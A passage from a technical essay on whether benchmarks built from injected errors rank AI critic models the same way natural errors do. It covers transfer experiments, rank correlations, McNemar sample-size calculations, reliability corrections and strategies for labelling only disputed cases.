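Wu and colleagues tested transfer under much tighter control. They trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. A fifth of the worked solutions in the training data contained injected errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. To test a model, they cut off a solution just after its first error and checked whether the model recognized the error. This error was either injected or made naturally by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

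| Model and task | Injected errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

On multiplication, the injector could reproduce nearly all the natural errors tested, so poor imitation doesn't explain the drop. For each of 100 natural errors, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 injected errors at the same point in the solution, and at least 95% of the natural errors appeared among them, digit for digit. The context still differed, because the injector chose steps at random, while a model makes natural errors at steps that are difficult for it. Those steps may well be difficult for it to check too.

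A critic built on a different model might recognize more of these errors. The experiment also doesn't show a reversal in ranking, since Qwen2.5 beats Gemma 3 on both kinds of multiplication error. It does show that developers can't use a critic's score on the kind of injected errors it trained on to estimate how many natural errors it will catch.

### Do the remedies improve the ranking?

Making injected errors realistic is sensible, but realism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a benchmark to rank critics correctly. Benchmark builders usually defend their injected errors as realistic. For example, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which presents a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, bases its injected errors on observed patterns "rather than arbitrary edits".

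Other fields have measured this by comparing rankings on synthetic and real data. *SPBench* (2026) compares methods for cleaning up seismic recordings. Kendall's tau between the synthetic and field rankings is 0.73 for removing random noise, 0.49 for filling gaps, 0.38 for suppressing surface waves and 0.24 for separating overlapping signals. Rankings agreed most on removing random noise, even though 70% of the methods scored clearly worse on field data, and agreed least on separating overlapping signals, where every method scored better on field data. Whether scores rose or fell overall therefore didn't indicate whether the ranking held.

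*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) tests four models that look for road debris in drone images. All four scored lower and raised more false alarms on synthetic images than on real ones, but their ranking stayed the same. The top model stayed first in all 10,000 resamplings of each image set. The lower ranks were less certain, and the full ranking matched the real one in only 71% of the size-matched subsets. The result shows that a synthetic test can identify the best model even if its scores are misleading, although these models were looking for debris rather than injected errors.

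Almost no studies of critics have applied a remedy and then checked whether the ranking moved closer to the ranking on natural errors. A few of the results already described allow a rough check.

There is little evidence so far that matching the types of injected errors to those of natural errors makes a benchmark a better proxy. Restricting PRMBench to its soundness types removed none of the six reversals between its ranking and ProcessBench's. That is a crude form of matching, but Wu and colleagues matched the types almost perfectly and still found a large drop in recognition.

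Taking the injected and natural errors from the same set of problems looks more promising. PRMBench takes its problems from MATH, and its critic ranking agrees better with the ranking on natural errors in MATH problems than with the ranking on natural errors in OlympiadBench problems. But most of that difference comes from one critic, Math-Shepherd, so this evidence is weak too.

Removing easy errors may also make the benchmark a better proxy. In Tsui's study, model rankings on realistic injected errors predicted rankings on natural errors somewhat better than rankings on trivial injected errors did. But the realistic set also used harder problems, which could explain the difference, and with 14 models it could also be chance.

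*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) removes easy errors more systematically. One model inserts errors into image captions, and a second tries to find them from the text alone. The first model keeps revising the errors to make them harder to find this way. A similar filter for mathematics could give a model each step without the problem or the earlier steps, and drop the errors it still finds.

This kind of filter should remove many editing traces. It also disadvantages the model used for filtering, and probably its close relatives, as may have happened to Gemini in FLAWS. The filtering model should therefore be left off the critic leaderboard.

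Another remedy is to add natural cases. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained a critic on about 7,600 injected errors, then added 848 cases based on its failures. Question-answering accuracy was 2.9 points higher in systems that used the improved critic. This is evidence for training on a mix of natural and injected errors, but they didn't test whether a mixed benchmark ranks critics better.

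A small share of natural cases has little effect on a benchmark's combined score. If critic A leads critic B by 5 points on injected errors and trails by 20 on natural ones, A still leads by 2.5 points on a benchmark with 10% natural errors. The order reverses only if the natural share exceeds 20%. Reporting the natural cases separately would reveal the disagreement at any share, provided there are enough of them to measure it.

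Using several models to write a test may reduce the influence of any one model's habits. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had language models write exam questions from documents. When they pooled questions from several writers, the ranking of the tested models correlated with the ranking on human-written questions at a rho of 0.91. The tested models varied widely in size, which tends to raise rho. Writing a question is also easier than writing a convincing mistake, so pooling may work less well for injected errors.

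### Conditions to check

An injected-error benchmark is a reasonable proxy for choosing between two critics if most of the following hold:

- One critic is at least as good on every type of error, or its lead is larger than the safe margin for the expected change in the mix.
- In a sample of natural errors from the intended use, few belong to types that the benchmark lacks.
- The problems are about as hard as those the critic will see, and the errors are about as hard to spot as those of the models it will check.
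- A classifier that sees only surface features separates injected errors from correct steps no better than it separates natural errors from correct steps.
- A reader who checked a random sample of the injected errors found nearly all of them to be wrong.
- Neither critic trained on the benchmark's source solutions or on errors from a similar injector, and neither wrote or filtered the errors.
- Both critics' false-alarm rates come from unaltered correct work of the intended kind, with the cut-off or prompt that the user will actually use.
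- The order of the two critics is the same on a separate set of natural errors, and that set is large enough to tell them apart.

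## How many natural errors are needed to check a ranking?

The number of natural errors needed depends on the purpose of the comparison. The number of erroneous solutions limits how precisely a benchmark measures detection rates, and the number of correct solutions does the same for false alarm rates. The number of critics limits how far a correlation between two benchmarks generalizes to other critics. A developer choosing between two particular critics needs only enough solutions of both kinds. Testing whether an injected-error benchmark ranks critics correctly in general also requires many critics, and the number of critics is usually the tighter limit.

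### Ordering two critics

Suppose critics A and B read the same $n$ natural errors. Errors that both catch or both miss don't help to separate them. Let $b$ be the number that only A catches and $c$ the number that only B catches. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses just these two counts. If the critics were equally good, each disagreement would be a fair coin flip, as *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* explains. The quantity

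$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would then be larger than 1.96 or smaller than -1.96 about 5% of the time.

To plan a study, let $\psi$ be the share of errors on which the critics disagree and $\delta$ the true gap between their detection rates. The measured gap, $(b-c)/n$, has a standard error of $\sqrt{\psi/n}$ if the critics are equally good and $\sqrt{(\psi-\delta^2)/n}$ if they differ by $\delta$. For an 80% chance of a significant result, $\delta$ has to equal 1.96 times the former plus 0.84 times the latter. Solving for $n$ gives

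$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

| Detection rates | Share of errors on which the critics disagree | Natural errors needed | Expected split of the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 50% (independent successes) | 390 | 117 to 78 |
| 60% and 50% | 20% | 155 | 23 to 8 |
| 5 points apart | 20% | 625 | 78 to 47 |

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly different approximation to plan comparisons of medical tests. That approximation gives 389, 148 and 619 for the same three cases.

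Disagreement between the critics matters so much because it is the source of the noise. The disagreement rate can't be smaller than the gap between their catch rates, so for rates of 60% and 50% it is at least 10%, and at that minimum about 77 errors would be enough. Stark and colleagues take independence as the upper limit, but two critics with opposite strengths could disagree more often than independent ones, for instance if one caught mostly calculation slips and the other mostly missing justifications. Two versions of the same model probably disagree less than a PRM and a general model do, so comparing them would take fewer errors.

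Halving the gap between two critics' scores roughly quadruples the number of errors needed to detect it. In one example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Very few sets of natural errors are that large.

Running each critic several times on the same errors also makes smaller differences detectable, and it costs far less than labelling more errors. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The analyst has to average the scores of the ten answers, because taking a majority vote would test a different critic, as QwQ's results on ProcessBench showed.

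The number of pairs needed also depends slightly on the choice of test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares several versions and finds that the exact version, which statisticians often recommend for small samples, needs noticeably more pairs. The mid-p version needs at most three more pairs than the plain version above.

### Correct solutions and false alarms

The same formula works for false alarms, with correct solutions in place of errors. Distinguishing a critic that rejects 5% of correct solutions from one that rejects 10% takes about 440 correct solutions if their false alarms are independent. It takes about 155 if the second critic also rejects every correct solution that the first one rejects.

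A study that has to show both differences must pass two tests. With an 80% chance of passing each, it passes both only 64% of the time. Stark and colleagues say the usual remedy is to plan for a 90% chance on each test, which gives 81% overall. In the case with 20% disagreement, this raises the number of errors needed from 155 to about 206.

Nobody knows in advance which solutions are wrong, so researchers have to collect more correct or more incorrect solutions than they need. Stark and colleagues describe a comparison of two scans for pancreatic cancer that needs 74 patients with the disease and 47 without. Since 47% of the patients have the disease, the study has to recruit 157 people to find 74 who do. With critics, the imbalance depends on how often the model that writes the solutions gets them right.

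The relative importance of erroneous and correct solutions for measuring ProcessBench F1 depends on the critic. If a critic locates 30% of errors and accepts 90% of correct solutions, a one-point mistake in measuring the first rate changes its F1 by 1.1 points, while a one-point mistake in the second changes it by only 0.1. For critics that accept nearly everything, which are common, extra labelling should therefore go into solutions with errors.

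### A perfect proxy can look poor

With few natural errors, even a flawless injected-error benchmark would seem to rank critics badly. Suppose critics' true detection rates on natural errors have a standard deviation of 10 points around 50%, and the injected-error score reproduces those rates exactly. The measured natural rates still contain sampling noise, which lowers the correlation. Charles Spearman, after whom rho is named, worked out by how much:

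$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{inj}}\,R_{\text{nat}}}, \qquad R_{\text{nat}} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v/n}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the critics' true rates, and $v/n$ is the noise variance with $n$ natural errors. $v$ is about 0.25 when the detection rate is near 50%. $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the reliability of the natural scores, meaning the share of their variance that isn't noise, and $R_{\text{inj}}$ is the reliability of the injected scores. In the table below, the true correlation and $R_{\text{inj}}$ are both 1.

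| Natural errors | Standard deviation of 10 points | 10 points, critics disagree on 20% of errors | Standard deviation of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The first and last columns of correlations treat the critics' noise as independent. When all critics are tested on the same errors, an unusually hard set lowers all their scores together, and this shared noise doesn't affect the correlation. The remaining noise variance is half the variance of the difference between two critics. If they disagree on 20% of errors, $v$ is about 0.1, and the middle column shows the correlations for that value.

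Someone choosing among the best few critics is closer to the case where the standard deviation is 3 points. In that case, a correlation of 0.5 on 100 natural errors could occur even if injected errors were a perfect proxy for natural ones.

The formula assumes that the noise is unrelated to the true rates and to the noise in the injected scores. It is exact for Pearson's correlation in a large pool of critics and only approximate for rho. Researchers can also use it in reverse to correct for noise, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Under the assumptions of the first column, a correlation of 0.60 on 25 errors would become about 0.85. But the correction widens the confidence interval by the same factor, and with few critics the corrected value can exceed 1. Anyone reporting it should also give the uncorrected value.

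Sampling noise can't explain the reversals between PRMBench and ProcessBench. The nine critics' ProcessBench scores have a standard deviation of 21 points, and the sampling noise in each is about one point, so the reliability is above 0.99. PRMBench's item noise is also tiny compared with the spread of its scores, so correcting the rho of 0.83 for noise would hardly change it.

### What ProcessBench and Hard2Verify can separate

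Rearranging the sample-size formula gives the smallest gap that a test set of a given size has an 80% chance of detecting. The table assumes that two critics disagree on 20% of cases.

| Test set | Erroneous solutions | Detectable gap, errors located | Correct solutions | Detectable gap, correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, GSM8K | 207 | 8.7 points | 193 | 9.0 points |
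| ProcessBench, MATH | 594 | 5.1 | 406 | 6.2 |
| ProcessBench, OlympiadBench | 661 | 4.9 | 339 | 6.8 |
| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | 759 | 4.5 | 241 | 8.0 |
| ProcessBench, all solutions pooled | 2,221 | 2.7 | 1,179 | 3.6 |
| Hard2Verify, general models | 158 | 9.9 | 42 | 19 |
| Hard2Verify, Qwen PRMs | 82 | 13.6 | 18 | none |

The pooled row slightly overstates the precision of ProcessBench's average detection rate. Zheng and colleagues weight the four subsets equally, so the 400 grade-school solutions count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH. This makes the average about as precise as a rate measured on 1,710 errors.

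Pandit and colleagues don't state how many of Hard2Verify's 200 answers contain an error, but their published rates fit 158 erroneous answers and 42 correct ones. For example, GPT-5 located the first error 62.66% of the time, which is 99 out of 158. The Qwen PRMs' rates fit 82 erroneous answers and 18 correct ones. The two Skywork PRMs' rates fit only 73 and 17, so even the PRMs may not all have been tested on the same answers.

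If two PRMs disagreed on 20% of 18 correct answers, they would differ on three or four. An exact test needs at least six disagreements to reach the 5% level, even if the same critic is right in all of them.

Hard2Verify can still support some conclusions. GPT-5 located 99 errors, well ahead of the open model gpt-oss-120B, which located 78. OpenAI's o3 located 74 and GPT-5-Mini 73, so the order of gpt-oss-120B and these two could easily be luck. If two critics disagreed on 20% of errors, confirming a true gap as small as that between gpt-oss-120B and o3 would take about 2,450 errors.

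### Steps are not independent errors

Hard2Verify has 780 wrong steps, which looks like a much larger sample than 158 erroneous answers. But a critic that misses the first error in an answer will often accept the steps that build on it, which also count as wrong. If an answer contains $m$ wrong steps on average and the results for two steps in the same answer correlate at $\kappa$, the steps are worth roughly

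$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\kappa}$$

independent ones. Hard2Verify has about five wrong steps per erroneous answer. With $\kappa = 0.5$, its 780 steps are worth about 263, and with $\kappa = 1$ they are worth 158. Answers vary in length, which lowers these figures further.

An analyst with step-level results doesn't need to guess $\kappa$. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only critic A judges step $i$ correctly, -1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Miller's clustered standard error for the average difference $\bar d$ adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

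$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Big(\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{cluster}} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The effect of clustering has to be measured case by case. For scores of Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, a ratio of 3.05 means that the questions give about as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions would.

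Hard2Verify's 200 answers should probably be clustered by problem, because they address only 80 problems and two models may well make the same mistake on one of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar difficulty by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites Messing's (2026) finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A study planned with such standard errors would need about three to six times as many items as its designers thought. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does the paired and clustered calculations.

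### The price of a natural error

Grading and reviewing one Hard2Verify answer took 153 minutes on average. Dividing the total time by the 158 erroneous answers gives about 3.2 hours per natural error. At that rate, the three cases in the first table would take about 1,260, 500 and 2,020 hours. Settling the order of gpt-oss-120B and o3 would take about 7,900 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one expert.

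Errors take longer to find as models improve. If only 20% of answers contained an error, finding each one would take about 13 hours at the same grading speed. For now, correct answers take longer to find than errors on Hard2Verify, at about 12 hours each. Official competition solutions would be easier to get, but a critic's false-alarm rate on polished human proofs may be quite different from its rate on a model's proofs.

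Zheng and colleagues don't report annotation hours for ProcessBench, but we can estimate from their agreement figures that experts did about 19,000 readings, including readings of discarded solutions, to produce 3,400 usable solutions. That is between eight and nine readings per natural error.

### More errors can't replace critics

Each critic contributes one point to a correlation. Testing the critics on more errors makes those points more accurate but doesn't increase their number. The table gives the approximate 95% interval for an observed rho of 0.83, assuming no item noise.

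| Critics | 95% interval for a rho of 0.83 |
|---|---|
| 5 | -0.23 to 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.36 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.72 to 0.90 |

Testing five critics on a million natural errors would not change the interval in the top row. It would establish how those five rank, which is all a developer choosing among them wants to know, but it would provide little evidence about a sixth critic.

Twenty critics is a realistic target, because running one on a labelled set takes little work. They should come from different families, since several versions of one base model add less information than the same number of unrelated models. Some should also play no part in building the benchmark. If builders adjust their injected errors until the ranking matches the natural one, the critics they used can no longer provide an independent test of the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues hide some models from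 the agent that builds the low-cost benchmark. They then collect fresh answers from every model and compute agreement separately for pairs that include a hidden model.

### Labelling only the disagreements

McNemar's test ignores cases on which two critics agree, so a developer can run both critics on many unlabelled solutions and have experts label only those where the verdicts differ. If both critics call a solution correct, or both name the same step as the first error, they are either both right or both wrong, so a label wouldn't change the comparison.

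Suppose two critics judge 200 new answers like those in Hard2Verify and their verdicts differ on 40. Labelling only those 40 takes about 100 hours, compared with 510 for all 200, and gives the same test of which critic locates more errors. It also shows which critic raises more false alarms. The saving is smaller if the critics often blame different steps and are both wrong, because experts have to read those answers to find out that both failed.

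The rates among the disagreements are not the critics' real detection rates. For critics that catch 60% and 50% of errors and disagree on 20%, the rates among disputed errors are 75% and 25%. To recover the real ones, experts should also label a random sample of the agreed cases, say one in ten, and the analyst should count each of these ten times:

$$\hat D = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i\, h_i}{\sum_i w_i\, e_i}$$

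Here $e_i$ is 1 if solution $i$ contains an error, $h_i$ is 1 if the critic caught it, and the weight $w_i$ is 1 for disputed cases and 10 for sampled ones. In the example, the random sample adds 16 answers and about 40 hours. It is also the only part of the procedure that can reveal errors both critics miss.

### Many cheap labels and a few trusted ones

A cheap judge can reduce the expert work further. It could be an AI critic that isn't one of the candidates. For each disputed solution, let $f_i$ be 1 if the cheap judge sides with A and -1 if it sides with B, and let $d_i$ be the experts' verdict on the same scale. The cheap judge labels all $N$ disputed solutions, and experts label a random $n$ of them. The estimate of A's advantage is

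$$\hat\mu = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_i - \lambda f_i\right)$$

The part of the estimate that uses the experts' labels corrects the judge's bias. If the judge picks A too often, the correction is negative on average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge, and a good choice is roughly the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'.

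In the case with a 5-point gap, 625 errors produce 125 disputed errors. Suppose the developer runs the critics on four times as many solutions and has the cheap judge label all the disputed errors. If the judge's labels correlate at 0.8 with the experts', about 54 expert labels give the same precision as 125 would without the judge. At a correlation of 0.5, the developer still needs about 100, so a mediocre judge saves little expert labeling.

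A judge's accuracy on disputed cases is uncertain. GPT-5, the strongest critic on Hard2Verify in 2025, flagged 79% of the wrong steps and accepted 94% of the correct ones, but solutions on which two decent critics disagree are probably harder than average. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a related method by Feng and colleagues (2026), who calibrate an imperfect AI judge to certify that a failure rate is below a set limit.

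Injected errors can't serve as the cheap labels here because the correction needs a cheap label and a trusted label for the same solution. An injected error is in a different solution from the one with the trusted label.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) predicts a new model's full benchmark score from 5% of the questions, which are chosen using the results of 30 models on every question. The predicted scores mostly preserve the ranking of models. This saves computing time, but most of the work with natural errors is labelling them, and the method needs all the labels before it can choose questions. It also works poorly when only a few models have results, as is usual with critics.

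### Which comparisons to test, and when to stop

Ten critics form 45 pairs. Testing every pair while keeping the overall chance of a false positive at 5% requires a much stricter threshold for each, which more than doubles the number of errors needed to test a single pair. A developer who only wants to know whether the top critic on injected errors is also the best on natural errors can compare it with its two closest rivals. Two comparisons need only about 20% more errors than one. The developer must choose the comparisons before anyone sees the natural-error results, since otherwise they could pick whichever pair happens to look different.

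Labeling also needs a stopping rule. Someone who tests for a difference after every batch of labels and stops at the first significant result will too often find one that isn't real. Five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Lowering the threshold to about 1.6% for each test brings that chance back to 5%.

The disagreement rate is the hardest quantity to guess in advance, so Stark and colleagues estimate it during the study. They start with the smallest sample that could be enough, which would be 77 errors for detection rates of 60% and 50%. They then estimate the disagreement rate, without looking at which test is ahead, and use it to calculate the final sample size. In their simulations, this did not raise the false positive rate. Estimating the disagreement rate is even easier for critics, because their verdicts show how often two critics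 disagree before anyone labels a solution.

The rule should also include the smallest gap that matters. If a loss of up to 5 points is acceptable, the developer can stop once the 95% interval rules out a larger loss. For two equally good critics that disagree on 20% of errors, this takes about 630 errors, no fewer than detecting a 5-point gap would. If the labelling budget runs out first, the developer should treat the critics as tied and use the cheaper one.
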